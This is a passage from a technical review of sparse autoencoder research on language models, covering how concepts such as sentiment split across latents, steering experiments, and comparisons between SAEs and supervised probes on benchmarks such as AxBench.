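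Labels didn't fully protect the probes from confounds either. Their scores held steady until the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training text reached about 0.5, then began to fall.

### Many latents for each concept

A low MCC shows that no single latent matches the label well, but it doesn't show why. The researchers therefore trained a probe on all the latents and recorded how important each latent $i$ was for predicting each concept $j$. Let $M_{ij}$ be that importance, scaled so that each concept's values add up to 1, and let $P_{ij}$ be the same numbers rescaled so that each latent's values add up to 1. With $K$ concepts and $N$ latents, the two scores are

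$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i M_{ij}\log_N M_{ij}.$$

Disentanglement, $D_i$, is 1 if a latent matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness, $C_j$, is 1 if a concept depends on only one latent and 0 if it depends equally on all of them. Because of the logarithm, completeness falls slowly as more latents share a concept. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, completeness is 0.75 for a concept that ten latents share equally and 0.25 for one that 1,000 share equally.

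Most latents tracked one concept (high disentanglement) in every SAE design, but each concept was spread over many latents (fairly low completeness). Probes on the full code also predicted the concepts accurately, so these SAEs did encode sentiment but split it across latents.

Completeness can exaggerate a split, because a probe may spread its weight across several latents that carry the same information. K-sparse probes avoid this problem, but the gains from adding latents still didn't diminish until the probes used at least ten. With TopK, SpaDE and the public SAEs, scores began to level off at around ten latents and came close to those of a probe on the whole activation.

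With the ReLU SAEs, scores were still rising between 10 and 50 latents. But these SAEs were hardly sparse, with about half of their latents active on a typical input, compared with less than 3% for the TopK SAEs, so this result is weak evidence about the SAEs people normally use.

The grammar may explain the split. Positive tone can appear in the subject ("the innovative company"), the verb ("celebrated") or a closing phrase ("beyond expectations"). An SAE could have a precise latent for each of these and no latent for positive tone in general. Many of the subjects are also specific to one domain, so a latent for "the innovative company" would carry information about both sentiment and the news domain.

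The researchers also raise the possibility that the concepts themselves may have more than one dimension, which wouldn't surprise them for something as varied as positive sentiment. A near-perfect probe doesn't rule this out, as in Olah's example of red shapes. The probes do show that one supervised direction is enough to detect positive sentiment in these sentences.

### Learning from differences between sentences

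The same experiment included a sparse shift autoencoder, which reconstructs the difference between two activations instead of a single activation. If $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the activations for two sentences and $\Delta x = \tilde{x} - x$, then

$$z = W_e(\Delta x - b_d) + b_e, \qquad \widehat{\Delta x} = W_d\, z + b_d.$$

Training minimises the squared error $\|\Delta x - \widehat{\Delta x}\|_2^2$ while keeping the average L1 norm of $z$ below a fixed limit. Anything the two sentences have in common cancels out in $\Delta x$, the encoder's input. The entries of $z$ can also be negative, so one latent can represent both a change from hostile to favourable and the reverse.

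In theory, the method works best when the sentences in each pair differ in only a few concepts. Choosing such pairs would be a form of supervision, but the researchers paired sentences at random. If every label is equally common, two random sentences differ in voice and in tense half the time each, in sentiment two thirds of the time and in domain three quarters of the time, so the average pair differs in about 2.4 of the four concepts.

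Even so, the sparse shift autoencoder had the highest MCC of the unsupervised methods on Pythia-70M, although on Gemma-2-2B it did no better than the public SAEs. Its score fell only when positive sentiment and science always occurred together, whereas the probes' scores fell at a weaker correlation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers trained the sparse shift autoencoder on the model's last layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer. In a second experiment, where past tense was correlated with passive voice, TopK scored highest of the unsupervised methods.

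### What happens when someone steers a single latent

High disentanglement suggests that changing a sentiment latent would change only sentiment. To test this, the researchers trained new probes on the model's last layer and used the gradient to estimate how much each latent contributed to each label's probe. They chose the latent with the largest average contribution and set it to five times its maximum value on the training sentences, leaving the reconstruction error unchanged. Then they measured how the predicted probability of every label changed.

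The selectivity of the latent chosen for label $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta \log p(z_j)|},$$

where the sum covers only the labels of other concepts. A latent for positive sentiment isn't penalised for making negative sentiment less likely. A score of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the side effects together. The table shows the mean and the highest score for each SAE.

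| SAE | Correlation in training text | Pythia-70M, mean | Pythia-70M, highest | Gemma-2-2B, mean | Gemma-2-2B, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.62 | 2.74 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

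Steering raised the probability of the intended label, but the side effects were large. Selectivity is the intended effect divided by the sum of the side effects, which has eight terms for a sentiment latent: two for voice, two for tense and four for domain. A selectivity of 0.30 therefore means the average side effect is $1/(8 \times 0.30)$, or about 42%, of the intended effect. The sparse shift autoencoder had the best mean on Pythia-70M when the training text was highly correlated, but it had no such advantage on Gemma-2-2B.

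The side effects were predictable in that steering two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). The researchers interpret this as evidence that the latents act on separate parts of the activation. However, the effects of overlapping latents would also add up if the later layers respond almost linearly.

These results are good evidence that a latent can track one concept on ordinary text and still change several when steered. They are weaker evidence that SAEs are worse than supervised directions in this respect, because the researchers steered only with SAE latents. A supervised sentiment direction might have changed the domain just as much. Setting a latent to five times its maximum also pushes the activation far outside its normal range. When the researchers steered Pythia-70M towards positive sentiment this way, one continuation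 ended up repeating "of the process".

The search may also have missed better latents. It selected each latent solely by the size of its contribution to the intended label, so it would have passed over a weaker latent with fewer side effects.

### One latent or the whole code as a classifier

In 2024, Gao and colleagues expected a good SAE to discover concepts such as sentiment, so they tested SAEs with one-latent probes. The best latents scored better in TopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs, and larger dictionaries generally did better. Scores also improved during training, even though training used no labels. The best latents beat the best single coordinates of the residual stream, but that baseline is weak because a concept's direction rarely lies along one coordinate.

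The researchers warn that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. It also can't distinguish a missing concept from one split across several latents, because in both cases no single latent predicts the label well. Splitting is the more likely explanation in Delisle and Tan's SST-2 tests, where 20 latents were enough to reach roughly 80–90% accuracy.

An informal experiment from 2023 shows that SAEs can also lose some information about sentiment. An independent researcher took short film reviews from IMDB, added a classification prompt, and recorded the activations of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M at the last token. Logistic regression classified the reviews less accurately from the codes of pretrained SAEs than from the original activations, in every layer tested.

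In the early layers, the classifier had low accuracy even on its own training examples, although a classifier with thousands of inputs should easily fit about a thousand reviews. Another researcher then looked at which latents had fired and found that accuracy was low because very few were active. In layer 2, only two latents fired, the same two on every review, so the classifier had just two numbers to work with, and neither latent was necessarily related to sentiment.

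In the last layers, hundreds of latents fired across the reviews. Even if none represented sentiment directly, together they could preserve much of the structure that separated positive reviews from negative ones. Sentiment was therefore mostly missing from the code in the early layers, while in the later layers it was probably split across many latents, with some of it lost. These were early SAEs with large reconstruction errors, so newer SAEs may lose less.

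### Steering sentiment with hundreds of latents

If an SAE has split sentiment across several latents, a researcher can try steering with many latents at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B with between 100 and 1,500 latents in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They used labelled film reviews to rank the latents by four measures: the difference in mean activity between the classes, the difference in how often each latent fired, a combination of the two, and mutual information with the model's behaviour. A language model judged how positive the steered text was.

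Steering success rose quickly with the number of latents, then levelled off or fell. The lower-ranked latents evidently contributed little, and some may have worked against the steering. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the columns marked "with neighbours", latents with similar decoder directions replace some of the ranked ones.

| Steering method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, with neighbours | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B, with neighbours |
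|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | – | 38.5 | – |
| Difference in means | 45.0 | – | 42.5 | – |
| Linear probe | 47.6 | – | 44.8 | – |
| Latents ranked by mean activity | 59.7 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Latents ranked by firing frequency | 47.4 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Latents ranked by both | 45.1 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Latents ranked by mutual information | 65.6 | 66.9 | 44.4 | 46.4 |

Even without neighbours, the sets of latents beat both supervised directions in five of eight cases, sometimes by a wide margin. But Liu and colleagues chose the number of latents for each ranking after seeing which number steered best, and this favours the SAE methods. The rankings were also unreliable across models. Ranking by mutual information gave the best result on Llama-2-7B and the worst of the four on Gemma-2-2B.

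To test whether the rankings overlook useful latents, Liu and colleagues compared each latent's direction with a linear probe for sentiment. The most similar latents usually ranked near the top, but a few ranked low. The researchers attribute this to feature splitting, where one part of a split concept fires strongly enough to rank high and another part doesn't. Their method takes high-ranking latents and adds the latents with the most similar directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones.

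This improved sentiment steering in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The rankings had therefore missed some relevant latents, but the gains were small compared with the differences between rankings.

Latents with similar directions don't always represent related concepts, either. Among the latents the researchers selected for reducing toxic language, one for differing views in relationships had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with one for women's health at work and 0.44 with one for programming errors. A latent for strong anger had a similarity of only 0.20 with one for profanity and strong negative emotion, so a researcher who grouped latents by direction alone could easily miss that anger and profanity are related.

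Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, also steered with a set of latents, which they selected by comparing how often each fired on positive and negative text. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts it had always continued negatively. Moderate steering made 98% of the continuations positive, while perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose only from 29 to 34. Stronger steering added less than one percentage point to the share of positive continuations and raised perplexity to 126. In Gemma-2-2B, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 41% to 74%.

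Such large effects show that the selected latents together contain a direction that controls sentiment, but not whether one of them would have been enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying latents can have unintended effects, and their sentiment scores cover fluency and variety but not whether the topic stayed the same.

### A small set chosen with labels

He, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the most informative list of sentiment latents in *SAE-SSV*, because they used labels to narrow the dictionary to a small set. First they kept the 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative film reviews, relative to the variation within each class. Next they trained 50 probes on random subsets of the reviews, averaged the weights, and kept the smallest number of latents that best separated the classes. Finally they used gradient descent to learn how much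 to change each latent. The loss rewarded moving the code towards the average positive review and away from the average negative review, and penalised unnatural text.

These are the ten latents with the largest learned changes in Llama-3.1-8B. The descriptions are shortened from the public database Neuronpedia, and some may be inaccurate.

| Latent responds to | Learned change |
|---|---|
| Negative views of film characters | −6.76 |
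| Criticism of performance or quality | −3.24 |
| Achievements in the entertainment industry | 2.79 |
| Punctuation and structural symbols | 2.32 |
| Professional achievement and recognition | 1.99 |
| Legal injunctions and restrictions | −1.89 |
| Abilities or skills in performance | −1.86 |
| Historical or legendary figures | −1.68 |
| Misinformation and contradictions | −1.46 |
| Disappointment or concern | −1.43 |

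Sentiment appears to be split unevenly across these latents. Several combine sentiment with a subject, such as film characters or professional success, and none represents favourable or hostile text in general. The first latent accounts for 52% of the squared length of the ten changes, and their participation ratio is only about 3.3. The latents for punctuation and legal injunctions have no obvious connection with sentiment. They could reflect quirks of the reviews, although sentiment at punctuation could also explain the punctuation latent.

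The learned vector steered better than any of four supervised or PCA-based directions fitted to ordinary activations. On Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded in 63.2% of cases, compared with 45.6% for the difference in means, the best of the four. The gap was 11.6 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B and 6.2 on Gemma-2-9B.

The vector's success seems to come mostly from the final training step. When He and colleagues skipped that step on Llama-3.1-8B and instead used the difference between the class averages for the selected latents, success was 13.7%, barely above the 12.3% without steering. None of the four comparison directions had this training. The experiment therefore shows that a few SAE latents are enough to build a good sentiment vector, but not that a vector trained the same way without an SAE would be worse.

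The vector, trained on film reviews written by GPT-4o-mini, also did less well on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. On these, steering raised success from 20.2% to 37.8%, while the share of incoherent or irrelevant output rose from 16.7% to 28.7%. Both sets are film reviews, so the subject doesn't explain the drop. The learned changes may partly fit the style of the generated reviews.

### Latents for particular emotions

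Studies of emotions can show whether an SAE divides positive and negative sentiment into narrower kinds of feeling. The largest, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026), tested seven Gemma and Llama models on 9,870 texts whose writers had reported what they felt. Each model had to choose among anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust.

The researchers set individual latents to zero at the last token and measured the change in the model's score for each emotion. They kept latents that mainly affected one or a few emotions, then looked for the smallest group that produced most of the effect. This group averaged 3.3 latents per layer for each emotion. That could be consistent with the ten or more latents that the artificial sentences required. If anger, sadness, fear and disgust each have about three latents, a researcher would need about a dozen to cover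 negative sentiment, or fewer if the emotions share some.

Fear depended on a few latents with strong effects, whereas disgust was spread across more latents with weaker effects. Disgust latents also tended to activate with anger latents. When Shu and colleagues copied the values of disgust latents into other texts, the model's answer often changed to anger. In some models, joy was split between one group of latents for social occasions and another for achievements.

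Some sets of latents were fairly specific to one emotion. Amplifying the disgust latents raised the model's F1 score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and left its scores for most other emotions unchanged. However, amplifying the surprise latents made the model worse at recognising nearly all emotions.

The model names the emotion right after the last token, so some latents at that token may represent the word "fear" as the next answer instead of the fear in the text. The latents' effects grew towards the final layers, as we would expect if they represented the answer. The study also used fairly narrow SAEs, with 16,000 or 32,000 latents, and wider ones might divide the emotions further.

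Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, found 310 latents in Gemma 3 1B that were active on emotional passages but almost inactive on neutral ones. The search used only eight passages of each kind, so many of these latents may respond to a passage's subject or literary style. Passages about different emotions also produced similar activity across these latents, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. When Glover steered with all the latents active on a passage, the output was the same whichever emotion the passage expressed. Much of the shared activity therefore reflected emotional content in general, not whether the emotion was pleasant.

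Another small experiment on Gemma 3 1B appears to offer the clearest contrast between an SAE and a direct search for directions. An independent researcher had the model write two stories for each of twelve emotions and recorded the activations from one middle layer. In a PCA on the twelve average activations, the first component separated happy from sad and explained 36% of the variance. The second separated excited from calm and explained 19%. A TopK SAE trained on the same 24 stories had latents for each emotion, with no emotions sharing a latent.

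The latents did not overlap across emotions because the researcher compared only those that were active for exactly one emotion, which forced the cosine similarity between emotions to be zero. Before this selection, the twelve emotions' average codes had cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.99. The SAE was also trained on just 14,252 tokens, about six for each of its 2,304 latents. With two stories per emotion, a latent labeled as grief could easily represent one story's characters or setting.

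The search for latents exclusive to one emotion would also have excluded the latent that matters most here, a general one for positive sentiment, because it should fire on happy, excited and calm stories alike. The PCA result shows that the activations contained a valence axis, but the experiment can't show whether the SAE had split that axis or represented it with a latent that the search excluded. The researcher could test this by looking for latents that fire on all the pleasant emotions and none of the unpleasant ones, using new stories that the SAE had not seen in training.

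## How SAEs compare with supervised methods across many concepts

Sentiment may be an unusually hard concept for an SAE, because it is broad and writers express it in many ways. Several studies have compared SAEs with supervised methods on dozens or hundreds of other concepts. The supervised methods usually perform better, but the margin depends heavily on how the researchers pick the latents.

### Concepts that began as latents

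AxBench, the benchmark that Xenos and colleagues used for steering, also tests detection. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took its concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 72 training texts that expressed it and 72 that didn't. The test texts included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

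They tried both using the latent whose description had supplied the concept and searching the dictionary for the latent that best separated the 144 labelled texts. Detection scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance, and steering scores run from 0 to 2. The table shows scores averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Use of labels | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | To fit a direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
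| Linear probe | To fit a direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | To fit a direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Word counts | To fit a classifier | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | To choose a latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |

(ReFT-r1 is a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, which trains one vector for both tasks.)

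Using labels to choose the latent closed 90% of the detection gap between the latent chosen by its description and the difference in means. Most of the gap therefore came from poor descriptions rather than the dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

The remaining gap of 0.025 is small, but a classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the best latents. Vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of these concepts, at least in texts that a language model wrote on request. The concepts also came from the SAE, so each should have had at least one latent, and AxBench therefore can't measure how often an SAE lacks a latent for a concept that people care about. In the artificial-sentence experiments on sentiment, which started from human labels, the best latents did far worse than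 the probes.

The gap between SAEs and supervised methods widened when concepts were rare. Wu and colleagues added texts without the concept until only about 1% of the test set contained it. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score of the described latents then fell from 0.77 to 0.28, while that of the difference-in-means method fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

Methods that detected concepts well did not always steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE latent, and choosing latents with labels greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The difference in means steered better than the described latent overall, but on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Prompting steered better than every method that edits activations, a reminder that steering scores measure control over the output and not the quality of a representation.

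### Scarce, unbalanced and wrong labels

There is good reason to expect SAEs to help when labels are scarce. Choosing one latent out of 131,072 takes only 17 yes-or-no decisions, while fitting a direction in Gemma-2-9B means setting 3,584 coordinates, so choosing a latent should leave less room for overfitting.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 two-way classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and happy tweets. They recorded the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and encoded it with Gemma Scope SAEs. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the classes.

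A single comparison could make either method look better than it is. For example, someone who tries enough SAEs will find one that does well on the test data by chance. The study therefore simulated a practitioner who has five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and picks whichever does best on validation data. It then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's test score.

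With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. Wrong labels would make the practitioner's validation data misleading, so to test their effect the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression while flipping up to half of the labels. The SAE probe did no better. The overfitting argument may be sound in principle, but any benefit was too small to make up for what the latents miss.

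Earlier reports of an advantage for SAE probes may have depended on weak baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using only the last token beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of 60 datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline probe that also uses earlier tokens and learns which ones to attend to. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that weak baselines don't explain every positive result, because studies also differ in their models, data and choice of latents.

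Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained for SAEBench. Probes on 16 latents did slightly better with the more recent designs, which included Matryoshka SAEs, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is compatible with Matryoshka SAEs ranking high in SAEBench's own sparse-probing test, because a design can do slightly better than other SAEs and still do worse than a probe on the full activation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these.

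One experiment appeared to favour the SAE. A single latent responded to ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. According to a vote among three large language models, about 25% of the labels on 1,000 of these sentences were wrong. On that 25%, the latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did.

However, the latent and the logistic regression had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so if the latent did better on the wrongly labelled sentences, it must have done worse on the others. A latent learned without the training labels is less likely to reproduce their mistakes, but it also can't benefit from the correct labels.

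### New languages, new questions and new jailbreaks

A latent that represents a concept in general should still detect that concept when the text changes. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, such as translations or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probes on these versions.

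The clearest failure involved the phrase "living room". One latent detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and in a test of 15 other languages it was most active on the English. A search on English text alone would have found a nearly perfect latent for the concept without revealing its limits. Removing latents that looked irrelevant to the task improved two of the SAE probes, but only by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than they had lost on the new text.

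Answerability, or whether a question can be answered from the information given, is closer to sentiment because it has no fixed vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for answerability latents in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model using 2,000 reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset. On other SQuAD questions, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%.

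The same latents and probes did not transfer reliably to four other datasets. In one, the model had to complete an equation that might contain an undefined variable. In another, it had to give the age of someone who might not be a celebrity. In layer 31, several latents and the probe did well on the equations. Some latents did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on new data.

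Heindrich and colleagues also found that layer 20 contained good latents for three of the new datasets, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. They see this as a failure of the search method, but it could equally be a case of splitting. A latent that responds to undefined variables would do well on the equations without representing answerability in general. With 131,000 latents to search, a few may also do well on any one dataset because of a quirk in how it was built. A fair comparison would also give the probe training examples from each new dataset.

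Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, tested them on a more practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Linear probes did better than SAEs and needed little compute. According to the summary in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the probes were nearly perfect on test prompts that used new jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards. The team had expected a probe on a few interpretable latents to be less prone to accidental correlations than a probe on the full activation. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

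### A supervised dictionary for names

Most of these tests use concepts that people chose, which the model might not use. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) avoids much of this problem by using a task whose mechanism other researchers had already traced. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The attention heads that do this depend on three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first.

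The researchers built a small dictionary from these attributes. For each possible value, they averaged the activations of the prompts that had it and subtracted the overall average $\bar{a}$. The vector for Mary as recipient is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \bar{a},$$

and the full reconstruction adds one vector for each attribute:

$$\hat{a} = \bar{a} + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}}.$$

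To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the supervised edit subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's. The edit counts as correct if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with the activation from a real prompt about Anna. The SAE edit removes one latent and adds another, so both methods make two changes. The researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because replacing nearly everything would change the name without separating it from the other attributes.

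Older ReLU SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary at these edits, even when the researchers trained them only on prompts of this kind. Training them on general web text made them worse still. Two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary, particularly when the researchers could pick the latents that best suited each edit.

SAEs did better here than in the other comparisons, but the setting helped. Makelov and colleagues used knowledge of the task when they trained these SAEs on its own prompts and set the TopK SAE to use exactly three latents at a time, one for each attribute. The prompts were also highly regular, and the activations came from attention heads, which carry less varied information than the residual stream. A sentiment SAE would need training texts that vary in sentiment and little else to have the same advantage.

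Makelov and colleagues report that their SAEs tended to capture concepts with large magnitudes, as we would expect from a squared-error loss, and to split what seemed to be single concepts across many latents. They reproduced both tendencies in toy models. The same difficulties therefore arise for names, which are about as discrete as a concept can be.

### Latents that detect and latents that steer

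The steering results in AxBench rest on the assumption that the latent that responds to a concept is also the one to amplify. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that these are usually different latents. They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the latent should promote if the later layers don't alter its effect.

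The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model then ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $\pi$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big[\Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\pi\Big]_{\text{amplified}} - \Big[\Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\pi\Big]_{\text{normal}}.$$

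A high score means the latent makes the model write the words on its list. Computing the score takes one pass through the model and no labelled texts.

In random samples of latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores occurred mostly in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few latents had both. A layer 8 latent that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A layer 22 latent had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

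The "primary" example suggests why a latent can detect a concept without steering the model toward it. A language model predicts the next token, so a latent that recognises a word may promote whatever usually follows it. Even latents with high scores on both measures tended to do this. One whose list began with "contact" made the model write "lenses". Similarly, a latent that fires on "masterpiece" could promote the words that follow it in reviews without making the text more favourable.

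Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, dropping latents with low output scores. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to a model's weights.

| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, all latents | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
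| SAE, all latents | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

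After filtering, the SAEs steered better than the difference in means in both layers and about as well as ReFT-r1. But filtering explains only part of their improvement over the original scores. In layer 31, three quarters of it came from repeating the test without filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge model could be responsible. They didn't rerun the supervised methods, whose scores might have risen too.

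The filter also removes concepts from the test. In the random samples, a threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60% of latents. The filtered SAE averages therefore describe the concepts that SAEs steer well, while the averages for supervised methods include all 500. If the only latent for a concept has a low output score, someone who needs that concept learns from the filter only that the latent is likely to steer poorly. That is still useful to know, and finding it out takes one pass through the model. The result is also good evidence that AxBench understated what the better latents can do.

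### Choosing latents with labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply more directly to AxBench by replacing the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, where users tag each post with its topics. For every latent and tag, they tested how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

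Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents gave AxBench scores close to the published LoRA score for several forums. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the latents came close to it on the concept rating, so most of the difference was in fluency and following the instruction.

To check that the new descriptions weren't simply easier to satisfy, Jørgensen and Hansen used the old descriptions to compare their chosen latents with random ones. The chosen latents still steered better, so the procedure had found better latents as well as better descriptions. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is surprising given how much it mattered in Arad and colleagues' work. Perhaps a latent that fires throughout posts on a topic is likely to affect what the model writes about.

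The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that best fitted a latent, whereas LoRA had to learn every concept on AxBench's list. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, so LoRA might have too. The procedure starts from the latents and looks for matching tags, so it doesn't guarantee a latent for any given tag.

The SAE was trained without labels, but it gave good results only after tens of thousands of human tags had been used to choose among its latents. Wu and colleagues used the same 144 labelled texts to choose a latent and to compute a difference in means, and the difference in means was better at both detection and steering. Anyone who already has labels for a concept can fit a direction in seconds, without training an SAE.

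Choosing latents with labels does not always work so well. A survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A difference in means computed on the activations scored 84.5, while one computed on SAE codes scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. The survey also cites a sentiment experiment on Gemma-2-2B in which the gain in F1 on SST-2 was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another. The choice of template could easily matter more than the choice between an SAE and a supervised direction.

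### Putting the labels into training

If labels improve the choice of latents, they might help more during training, when they could prevent a concept from splitting. ReFT-r1 is close to an SAE latent trained with labels. It learns one vector $w$ for each concept and scores a token's activation $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. During training, it adds $w$ to the activations in proportion to its highest scores on the text, and adjusts $w$ so that the model is more likely to produce answers that express the concept. A penalty pushes the remaining scores towards zero.

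ReFT-r1 trains a separate vector for each concept, so a concept can't be divided among several units. It detected concepts about as well as the difference in means and steered more than twice as well. Its detection performance comes from the labels. Its advantage in steering probably comes from training on the model's output, because the difference in means used the same labels but wasn't trained that way. Wu and colleagues built ReFT-r1 dictionaries for all of the roughly 16,000 concepts on one Gemma Scope list, so the approach can match the size of a modest SAE. But these dictionaries include only the concepts on the list, and they aren't trained to reconstruct the activation.

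A hybrid would keep the SAE's reconstruction loss and add a term for labelled texts. In the earlier absorption example, the general sentiment latent had the value $1 - \delta$ on texts with the word "masterpiece", and the sparsity penalty favoured full absorption ($\delta = 1$). Suppose the loss also charges $\beta$ times the squared gap between the latent's value and the label, which is 1 for positive texts. On these texts the total is

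$$\lambda\big(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\big) + \beta\,\delta^2.$$

With $\beta = 5\lambda$, the minimum moves from $\delta = 1$ to about $\delta = 0.09$. The general latent has a value of 0.91 on texts where it was previously zero, and the "masterpiece" latent contains only a little of the general direction. So the term would restore recall and make the two latents easier to edit separately, but it would slightly reduce sparsity.

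In practice, only a few training texts would have labels. If one text in a thousand were labelled, $\beta$ would need to be about a thousand times larger for the same average effect, and the latent could then overfit the labelled texts. The latent would also pick up any confound in the labels, as a difference in means does. The $\beta$ term would counter absorption only for the labelled concepts, so the sparsity penalty could still cause it for all the others.

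### Discovering concepts and using known ones

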